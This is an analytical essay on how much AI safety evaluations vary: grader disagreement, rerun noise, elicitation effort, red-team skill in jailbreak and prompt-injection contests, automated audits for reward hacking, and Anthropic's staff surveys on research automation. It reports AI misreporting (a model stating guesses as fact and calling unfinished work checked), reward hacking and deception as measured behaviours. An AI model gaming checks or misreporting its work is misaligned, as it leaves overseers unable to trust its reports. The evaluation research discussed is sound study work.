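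Raters can reach similar totals while disagreeing on many individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 overall results of 82% and 80%, but they gave opposite verdicts on 26 of the 120 conversations.

| | Opus 4.7: not deceptive | Opus 4.7: deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: not deceptive | 84 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5: deceptive | 12 | 10 |

The two graders, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, agreed little, with a kappa of only about 0.30. Opus 4.7 more often flagged slight concessions by the model to user pressure, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. The ten-part rubric was not the main cause of the disagreement. When the researchers replaced it with a single overall question about deception, both graders arrived at 84% but still disagreed on 20 conversations.

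The choice of grader moved the result by 15 points, much more than random variation did. Five repeated gradings by GPT-5.5 gave results between 81% and 83%, and three new sets of conversations gave between 82% and 87%. Asking GPT-5.5 to flag only unambiguous evidence of deception, rather than any plausible sign of it, raised the result from about 80% to more than 90%. Replacing the simulated user also raised it above 90%.

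A company that repeats its test several times with the same grader and gets stable results has measured only a small part of the variation. Other reasonable testers might have chosen a different grader or standard of evidence, and the company can't learn from its repeated runs what they would have found.

In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the size of the effect depended on what the test measured. Changing how the conversations were steered moved the result by more than 30 points on tests of how models respond to people in crisis. None of the changes they compared moved it by more than about 6 points on tests of whether models infer sensitive facts about users. The study had no human ratings to compare the graders with.

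More detailed rubrics also wrongly fail more good conversations when a single violation fails the whole conversation. Suppose a grader checks ten criteria and wrongly reports a violation of each one 2% of the time, independently. It will fail about 18% of good conversations. With five criteria, it would fail about 10%. Two teams with equally accurate graders could therefore report quite different results because one had divided the same rule into more criteria.

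### From single answers to a verdict

Whether noise in individual ratings makes the final verdict noisy depends on how the company combines the ratings. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study with an explicit formula for combining them. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model's help and some with only internet searches. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had helped. If their scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert joined them. The researchers then averaged the scores.

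For the main verdict, the model's help had to raise scores by a statistically significant amount of at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revisions of existing ones. Only the radiological plans met this condition. Averaging makes such a comparison fairly robust to noise in the experts' scores. If each expert's score contained 20 points of independent noise on a 100-point scale, the average of four scores would contain 10. A comparison of 45 assisted plans with 90 unassisted ones would then contain less than 2 points of noise from the experts, far below the 10-point requirement.

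Another of Amazon's criteria is more vulnerable to rating errors. It was met if experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of the assisted plans. Suppose that the instruction is slightly below expert level in each of 100 plans, but experts overrate it one time in eight. About 12 plans will get the higher rating, so the model will meet the criterion even though none of its instruction was expert-level. Noise in the ratings can therefore bias a count of cases above a high bar. The actual shares ranged from 19% for biology to 69% for chemistry, so such errors could matter more to the biology result.

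Most threshold determinations have no such formula, and assessors who accept every score may still weigh the scores differently. In *FUSE*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave more dangerous answers than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo when it answered, but it returned nothing to 17% of the harm questions, probably because a separate filter had blocked the reply. Its expected harm is 64 if blank replies count as safe, and 77 if they count as answers of average severity because someone might switch off or bypass the filter. GPT-3.5 Turbo's expected harm is 70, so two assessors who agree on the score for every answer could still disagree about which model is more dangerous.

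Even if the experts agreed, their scores could still be inaccurate. Nobody carried out the attack plans in Amazon's study, so Gupta and colleagues describe the experts' estimates of success as projections. Psychiatrists do find out what happens to some of their patients, but Rater A told Jafari and colleagues that the profession predicts suicide risk with only 54% accuracy.

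## How far red teams and test runs differ

The raters in these studies all scored existing outputs. A developer first has to produce the outputs, using test runs and red teams. Red teams are people or programs that try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find its weaknesses before release. A second test run or red team would have produced different outputs. An audit in which assessors read finished case files would miss this variation, because every assessor would see results from the same run and the same team.

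The variation comes from chance, the choice of test questions, how hard the testers try, and who does the attacking. Chance is the easiest source to measure, but probably not the largest.

### Repeating the same test

AI models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran three models ten times on 500 real software problems in each of several set-ups. The best and worst scores from ten runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning the models' randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation, because small differences in how computers process the calculations remain. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the model then often pursued a different solution.

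Results on individual problems varied far more than the totals. One model solved 34% of the problems on an average attempt, but solved 53% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so for some dangers the 53% is the relevant figure. Two teams with identical data could put the model on opposite sides of a threshold if one reported the average and the other counted any success.

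A model's overall score can stay nearly the same from run to run even when its results on many individual items change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a mid-range model, chosen because it was likely to be inconsistent. The standard deviation of its overall score was less than one point on a 100-point scale, but it passed 16 of the 32 test items in some runs and failed them in others.

A model's scores vary most between runs on tasks at the edge of its ability. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them. Few of the 50 tasks were at the edge of Astra's ability.

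The ranking of models is also steadier than their scores. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight AI agents on speeding up software over three rounds. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but their order hardly changed. The best agent came first every time, with scores of 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, yet it would have exceeded a 35% threshold in only one of the three rounds.

### Choosing the questions

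Even a model that always gave the same answers would score differently on another, equally suitable set of questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates this variation, called data noise, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Their variances add up:

total variance = prediction variance + data variance

To separate prediction noise from data noise, testers ask each question several times. The variation in answers to the same question measures prediction noise, and the variation in success rates between questions measures data noise. For questions marked right or wrong, the total variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's average score. Dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one.

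Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so most of the effect of difficulty cancels out in the comparison. On a set of 500 maths problems, prediction noise was about twice as large as data noise. Averaging repeated runs therefore makes much smaller differences detectable. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for the result to be statistically significant if each model answered once, but by only 2 to 4 points with averaging. On another programming test, however, data noise was larger when the models' randomness was set low.

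A threshold determination compares one model with a fixed line, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't cancel out. The curve that Wang fits to the models' success rates implies that prediction noise and data noise then contribute about equally to the variance. Even unlimited reruns would therefore remove only about half the variance and reduce the standard error by about 30%.

Suppose a company treats a score of 60% as a sign that a model may have crossed a threshold. It draws 100 questions from a large pool, and the model scores 65%. Over repeated runs, the model always solves 40 of the questions, never solves 10, and solves the other 50 half the time.

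- The total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.
- The prediction variance comes only from the 50 uncertain questions, and is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.
- The data variance is the remainder, 0.1025.

After one run, the standard error is the square root of 0.2275 / 100, or 4.8 points. The 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction. The table shows how the range would change if the company repeated the test or used more questions of the same kind, assuming the average score stayed at 65%.

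| Questions | Runs | 95% range for the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 55.7% to 74.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 58.4% to 71.6% |
| 100 | Unlimited | 58.7% to 71.3% |
| 400 | 1 | 60.3% to 69.7% |
| 400 | 10 | 61.7% to 68.3% |

Rerunning the original 100 questions any number of times would not rule out a true score below 60%. Asking 400 questions once gives a narrower range than asking 100 questions ten times, with fewer than half as many answers. But good questions about dangerous abilities are hard to write, and a company may not have 400.

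Data noise matters only if the questions are meant to measure a wider ability. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. For the same reason, Astra's takeover of a hardened operating system shows that Astra can do it, and the result needs no error range. The range matters much more when a company wants to conclude from a low score that a model is safe.

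Until recently, safety researchers often ignored these ranges. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, March 2025) argued that many tests were too noisy to compare attacks and defences fairly. Commonly used test sets contained only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some studies used as few as 40. If 75 out of 150 requests get past a model's safeguards, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Technical choices added more variation. The same attack on the same small model succeeded 71% to 85% of the time, depending on details such as text formatting and numerical precision, and a careful researcher might have chosen any of the set-ups.

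Some of this has improved. Several of the 2026 studies repeated their runs three to ten times, researchers can now use Wang's method to separate the kinds of noise, and public competitions collect hundreds of thousands of attacks. But small samples are still common, especially for difficult or expensive tasks.

### How hard the testers try

The amount of elicitation can change a score more than chance does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and let the models submit many answers to each task.

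| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

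The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Still, two competent teams could score the same model 12 points apart on one test and almost identically on another. Neither team could easily tell which kind of test it had without trying the larger budget.

Extra attempts also helped. The models' best answers scored 6 to 17 points higher than their first ones, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points if the models learned after each one whether it was correct, and 9 points if they didn't. Hackers usually find out quickly whether an attack has worked, so testing with feedback is realistic for cybersecurity. It is less realistic for biological weapons, because someone planning one may not learn of a mistake for weeks.

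These gains are somewhat inflated because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The scores therefore measure how well a model can do when somebody can recognise the right answer.

In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that budget didn't show the most they could do. Newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A company that keeps its old budget to compare models over time may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

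Too little effort on elicitation almost always makes a model look less capable, so results are biased if every team does too little. If teams make different amounts of effort because nobody has told them how much is enough, the resulting gap between their results is noise. Anthropic no longer reserves a fixed share of computing power for elicitation, which leaves more room for effort to vary between teams.

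### Who does the attacking

Red-teaming depends on ingenuity, which varies greatly from person to person. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active participants solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. A company that relied on one participant chosen at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of picking someone who failed to solve the last task.

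In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of roughly 300 paid testers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some testers were also much more effective than others.

The competitions have since become much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every category of behaviour the organisers targeted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

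Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced these results. They found five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only slight changes, and four of these each came from a single person. The most successful family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Someone else might have discovered it eventually, but a smaller exercise without the person who did could easily have missed it.

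Results also depend on how much time a red team has. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says the team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological weapons, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found that time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. A team with half an hour to test a model like the one in the talk might find plenty of problems with other kinds of harm and report that the biological safeguards had held.

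Access to the system probably makes a large difference too, although the evidence comes mostly from companies describing their own collaborations. When outside experts tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in 2025, VentureBeat reported that 16 attacks by a group of biosafety specialists exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. It attributed the real breakthrough to AISI, which could see the agent's internal reasoning. OpenAI says it also created special configurations for AISI, and that AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic writes that it gave government testers the scores of its safety filters, which helped them refine their attacks. Neither company had a comparable team attack the same system without this access, so nobody knows how many problems such a team would have missed.

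### Three teams and Claude Fable 5

Several teams tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), AISI developed a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, with no universal jailbreak (one that works for a wide range of harmful requests) found below an estimated cost of $14,000. AI4I's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model resisted most automated attacks but that the remaining weaknesses were larger than overall figures suggest.

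These results are compatible. AISI may have had better access, Anthropic may have changed the safeguards between tests, and the teams were not all looking for the same thing. The comparison is poor evidence of how much equally equipped teams would differ, but it does show that readers could form very different impressions of the model depending on which one of the three reports they saw.

### Agreeing on what counts as a success

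Red teams' results differ partly because the teams count successes differently. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Many successful attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them against the same model, though at least half worked again on Claude and GPT models. One team might count an attack that works half the time as a serious weakness, while another might fail to reproduce it and dismiss it.

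Raters also disagree about whether individual attacks succeeded. *STAR* (2024) cites two earlier studies that found high rates of such disagreement. The 2025 contest used automated judges and let participants appeal to human experts. This produces a final score but doesn't show how often two experts would have agreed.

Developers and outside testers have different incentives when they classify a weakness. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that AI companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity. In June 2026, the US government responded to a jailbreak of an Anthropic model. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and still said that nobody had found a universal one against Claude Mythos. Both statements can be true, but a reader could easily misread "no universal jailbreak" to mean that nobody had got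 past the safeguards.

### Changing only the instructions

Red teams also receive different instructions. The instructions that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and many reports didn't disclose them. To measure the effect, the researchers had the same AI attacker follow 45 versions of instructions adapted from five real exercises. It made 22,500 attacks on five models.

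About 22% of the attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, compared with 14% when they did not. The success rate was 15% when the instructions defined the harm and 19% when they didn't. It was 18% for short instructions, 15% for medium-length ones and 19% for long ones. These features came with the five original texts, so something else about those texts may explain part of the differences.

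The researchers deliberately varied how specifically the instructions named a harm, which makes that result easier to interpret. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general but only about 5% when they named a more specific harm. A company that wrote very precise instructions to be thorough could have concluded that this model was safer. This pattern did not hold for every kind of harm, and the attacker was an AI model, so human testers might respond differently.

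### Automated auditors

Developers increasingly use AI models to look for misbehaviour in other models. In a widely used tool called Petri, an auditor model invents a situation, such as a programming job, and plays both the user and the computer system. Judge models then score the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of giving the auditor extra material.

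They tested three kinds of misbehaviour, and the results changed most for reward hacking, in which a model makes the checks on its work pass without doing the work. Some auditors received a real software project as inspiration, while others received records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark and a summary of that benchmark. The table shows the average scores, nearly all from 20 audits. Higher scores mean more reward hacking.

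| Auditor | Tested model | No extra material | Software project | Past records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's average ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, even though the model and the definition of the misbehaviour stayed the same. One company could have reported that the model almost never cheats while another reported that it nearly always does.

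The past records were less useful than they appeared. Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase by giving the auditors only the benchmark's summary, probably because it describes how to set up tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The increase also disappeared when they described reward hacking in different words. Neither the records nor the summary had a consistent effect on the other two misbehaviours, following harmful instructions and endorsing bad work under pressure from a user.

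The reason the software project lowered the scores is less clear. It may have limited the range of situations the auditor came up with, causing the audit to miss real misbehaviour. Or it may have made the situations more realistic and the tested model more careful, which would make the lower scores a better guide to real use. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the judges did rate the situations as more realistic when the project was included.

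Those realism ratings are weak evidence because the judges hardly agreed on them. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75 for the behaviour scores but never above 0.15 for realism. Slater and colleagues suggest that most of the realism scores were bunched together, which lowers alpha even if judges differ only slightly. That is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. In the reward-hacking audits, two of the three judges ranked the situations fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.68, while the third had correlations of only about 0.3 with each of them. The study had no human judges for comparison.

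Poor agreement on realism matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If a company can't tell whether a scenario was convincing, it doesn't know how well good behaviour in that scenario predicts behaviour in real use.

### What "no serious problem found" means

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. That calculation assumes future attackers will be like the testers, which is doubtful when skill is so unevenly distributed.

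Suppose attempts succeed 0.5% of the time on average, as they did against Claude Opus 4.5. If all testers are equally good, one who makes 100 attempts will find nothing about 61% of the time. Now suppose one tester in ten succeeds on 5% of attempts and the others never succeed. The average is still 0.5%, but a randomly chosen tester who makes 100 attempts will find nothing about 90% of the time.

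| Exercise | Equal skill: finds nothing | Unequal skill: finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One tester, 100 attempts | 61% | 90% |
| One tester, 1,000 attempts | 0.7% | 90% |
| Ten testers, 100 attempts each | 0.7% | 35% |

When testers differ in skill, adding nine more testers helps a great deal, while giving the same tester ten times as long hardly helps. A company that reports only the number of attempts, and not how many testers made them, therefore leaves out much of what readers need to know. Feffer and colleagues add that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", however many people take part.

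When two teams estimate the same quantity, averaging their results usually brings the company closer to the truth. The company shouldn't average the results if one team finds a working jailbreak and the other finds none. Once the company has confirmed that the jailbreak works, the other team's failure to find it shows only that the jailbreak was hard to find.

A company that always relied on the most successful team would eventually give every model a failing grade, since entrants in the 2025 contest found ways to make all 22 models misbehave. It is more useful to ask how much skill, time and money an attacker would need. FAR.AI roughly answered this for Claude Fable 5 by reporting a cost below which its team found no universal jailbreak. A better-equipped team might find a cheaper one, so the figure is FAR.AI's estimate rather than a fixed property of the model. If several teams with the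 same access and instructions each produced such an estimate, the company could measure how much the estimates differed.

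## What surveys of staff and experts show

Once a model passes nearly all of a developer's tests, the developer has to rely more on the opinions of people who know the model well, and a survey is the simplest way to collect them. Anthropic surveyed its staff in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The results are probably the best published evidence of how much a developer's own staff agree about a threshold, although Anthropic did not design the survey to measure that.

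### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Under the policy then in force, a model crossed the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company's automated tests could no longer rule this out for Opus 4.6. On one set of research tasks, only a score below 0.60 would have ruled it out, and the model scored 0.61. In another test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The verdict therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

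Anthropic asked survey respondents whether better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It had some reason to doubt those answers, because several of the five had given others that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

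That was not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. The evaluation nonprofit METR learned this when it reviewed this part of the risk report with access to unpublished details. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

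| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

### METR's objections

METR published two versions of its review in May 2026. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), omits the objection about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it keeps the other criticisms. METR called two of the survey's flaws significant, meaning that they add real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion. These were the choice of answers and doubt about whether staff can judge such things accurately at all. METR called the leading wording, the one-sided follow-up and the small sample minor.

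The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same option as one who put it at 49%. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey would have been unanimous, and Anthropic would still have been close to having an automated researcher. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. Percentages would also have let Anthropic measure how much the estimates below 50% varied.

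METR's experiments on how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people are well calibrated when they answer questions about AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical of predictions about what a model could do with better tools when the respondents had spent little time with that model.

The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers, because it showed employees both what was at stake and what the survey's writers expected. The title referred to "ASL 4", the stricter safety level under consideration, and the opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

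METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but it found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. Checking only one side's answers can distort a result even without pressure. Suppose 100 employees answer, of whom 60 think replacement is unlikely and 40 think it is likely. Ten people in each group misread the question and choose the wrong answer. The mistakes cancel out, so the count is still 60 to 40. If the company then speaks only to the 40 who chose "likely", it will find their ten mistakes but miss the ten on the other side, and the count will change to 70 to 30.

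Fingerprint examiners who were retested after seven months changed about a tenth of their decisions. If Anthropic's staff were about as consistent, one of the 11 who said "unlikely" might have answered differently a second time. The one-sided follow-up probably deserves more weight than METR gave it, because without it Anthropic would have had to report that nearly a third of respondents thought the model was at or near the threshold.

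Even the first count is imprecise because the sample was small. If the 16 respondents had been a random sample, the share of all technical staff who would have chosen one of the higher answers could have been from 14% to 56%. A larger sample was evidently possible, since Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in a separate study of how they use Claude. With that many people and the same share of higher answers, the range would have been 24% to 40%. But a larger sample would not have corrected the wording or the choice of answers, so METR had good reason to consider the sample size a lesser problem.

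METR also questioned whether Anthropic had asked the right question. A model that did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research would not fully replace a researcher, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously and create much the same danger. An accurate answer to the survey would therefore not have settled how large the risk was.

### Agreement despite weak evidence

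METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this view largely on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests of the model. Opus 4.6 had also been on sale for months without any credible report that it had automated much of a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the risk report alone.

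Much of that outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. In the spring, METR could take reassurance from months of public use, which Anthropic could not have used to justify a release in February. When two assessors reach the same verdict from different evidence, we also learn little about whether they would have agreed if given the same evidence.

METR's independence was limited because the pilot's terms let Anthropic redact sensitive information and veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR published criticism of the company.

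A mistaken verdict would have changed little for Opus 4.6. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply its third level of security and argue that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. The security was already in place, and Anthropic had decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage whatever the verdict. The same evidence would have been much less adequate if a release had depended on it.

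### Noise or misunderstanding

Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 respondents, 55 (46%) at first disagreed about whether replacement within three months was likely. This is close to the rate that coin tosses would produce. Only part of this disagreement can count as noise, because the respondents were not all judging the same thing.

Respondents answered for their own areas of work, so an engineer who said "likely" and a researcher who said "unlikely" could both have been right. Anthropic had included infrastructure and maintenance staff as well as researchers, reasoning that heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

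Anthropic's explanation that some people had a different threshold in mind would account for another part of the disagreement. If it is correct, those employees understood the question differently from their colleagues but did not necessarily disagree about the model, so their first answers would be weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was near the threshold. But the executives who make the formal decision have to interpret similar wording. If several technical employees misread a question about a job they know well, executives could also read the wording differently and reach different verdicts for that reason alone.

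The employees who became more pessimistic on reflection come closest to showing occasion noise, since the same person gave a different answer about the same model. But the follow-up conversation may have changed their answers by giving them new information or a clearer definition. Anthropic did not report how many of the five had misunderstood the question and how many had changed their minds, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disagreement came from each. A follow-up that asked all 16 people how they had understood the question would have made this possible.

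Before the survey, Anthropic had not decided how many positive answers would mean that the model had crossed the threshold. It expected a model that had crossed it to receive "many affirmative responses" in most or all areas of the company's research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the survey was meant to inform, therefore had to decide afterwards what counted as many.

### From 30% to 700%

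The same employees estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. The answers ranged from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to 8 times their usual output. The median was 100% and the mean was 152%. One very high estimate can raise the mean of such a small group. If all 16 answered and only one said 700%, the mean of the other 15 was about 115%.

Much of this range may be real, because AI helps more with some jobs than with others. But people may also have meant different things by productivity. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half on work that AI doesn't speed up, and a model makes the coding four times faster. The engineer could report a gain of 300% by counting only the coding, or a gain of 60% by counting all the work, since a week's work now takes five-eighths of a week.

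Anthropic's next survey on productivity had the same problem. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model described in April 2026, Anthropic reported a wide range of estimates with a geometric mean of about four times the output without AI. A geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers, is less sensitive to extreme answers than an ordinary mean, but it can still hide wide disagreement. If four people answer 2, 2, 2 and 32, their geometric mean is 4, although nobody answered anything near 4.

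Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it is unclear what Anthropic meant by productivity. On one straightforward reading, the claim is that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour. Redwood Research would expect far faster AI progress if that were true. An employee who meant only that some tasks took a quarter of the time would be claiming much less.

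Anthropic did not treat the estimate as a measure of research progress. It argued that progress also depends on computing power, and that the overall pace would double only if staff were roughly ten times more productive than they reported. It also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. Anthropic acknowledged that checking mainly the positive claims introduced some selection bias, as it had in the follow-up to the earlier survey.

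Background knowledge may also affect the answers. METR (2026) asked technical staff how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed. METR suspects that they had in mind earlier findings that people's perceived gains from AI differ from their actual gains. If so, the groups differed in strictness, much as individuals do in level noise. But METR's staff may also do work that AI helps with less. A developer could therefore get a higher or lower average by choosing a different group to ask.

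### Before and after Opus 4.6

Anthropic's staff surveys are hard to compare over time because the company changed who answered, what it asked and how it used the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports on a survey of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. None believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic based its verdict on both the survey and benchmark results, which had only just reached the level at which it could no longer easily rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

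| Model | Staff | First answers | Main basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 heavy users | None thought it could replace an entry-level employee | Benchmarks, the survey and general impressions |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 from mixed roles | 2 said already, 3 said likely within three months | The survey |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 said already, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | Daily use |
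| Mythos 5, June 2026 | No replacement survey reported | | Daily use and measures of the pace of progress |

The number of higher answers rose from none of 18 for Opus 4.5 to five of 16 for Opus 4.6. If both groups had been random samples with the same opinions, all five would have fallen in the second group less than 2% of the time. But three of the five depended on further improvements over three months. Only two people thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace a researcher, and the difference between none of 18 and two of 16 could easily be due to chance. The question may therefore explain as much of the apparent jump as the model does.

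The surveys of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview produced almost the same first answers, five of 16 and five of 18, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable and Anthropic considered its improvement faster than the earlier trend. Staff may have applied a stricter standard to the new model, perhaps because they understood the threshold better or were used to more capable tools. Chance could also have hidden a real change, since surveys this small can't reliably detect even a fairly large one.

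This time, Anthropic did not ask respondents who gave higher numbers to reconsider, though it suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered those numbers, as it had before. Reporting the original answers was an improvement because readers could judge them. Discounting only the higher answers still assumes that any mistaken answers were too high.

By then the survey question no longer matched the threshold. Under the revised policy, a model had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model could replace every entry-level researcher and still be below the threshold, or meet it by dramatically speeding up progress without replacing anyone. The survey therefore became supporting evidence. The main evidence was that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview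 extensively and did not think it was close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

The Responsible Scaling Officer reached that conclusion through qualitative judgement, based on talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for it was hard to show to outsiders, and that the company was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. Such a judgement can draw on far more information than a short survey, but one person's impression of conversations with 18 people can't be used to calculate how much they disagree.

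Anthropic did not need to settle the question again for two later models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because they were not more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was more capable, and Anthropic again relied mainly on daily use to settle the question. It added that the model's capabilities had not risen faster than the recent trend and that unpublished internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its progress. Whether AI had doubled that pace was later disputed.

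Anthropic also collected examples of Mythos 5's mistakes from 886 everyday uses. In 41 uses the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Outsiders can examine such examples more easily than an employee's opinion, but Anthropic gave no comparable error rates for human researchers. Readers might disagree about whether guessing in fewer than one use in 20 is close to professional work or bad enough that a researcher who did it every week would soon lose the job.

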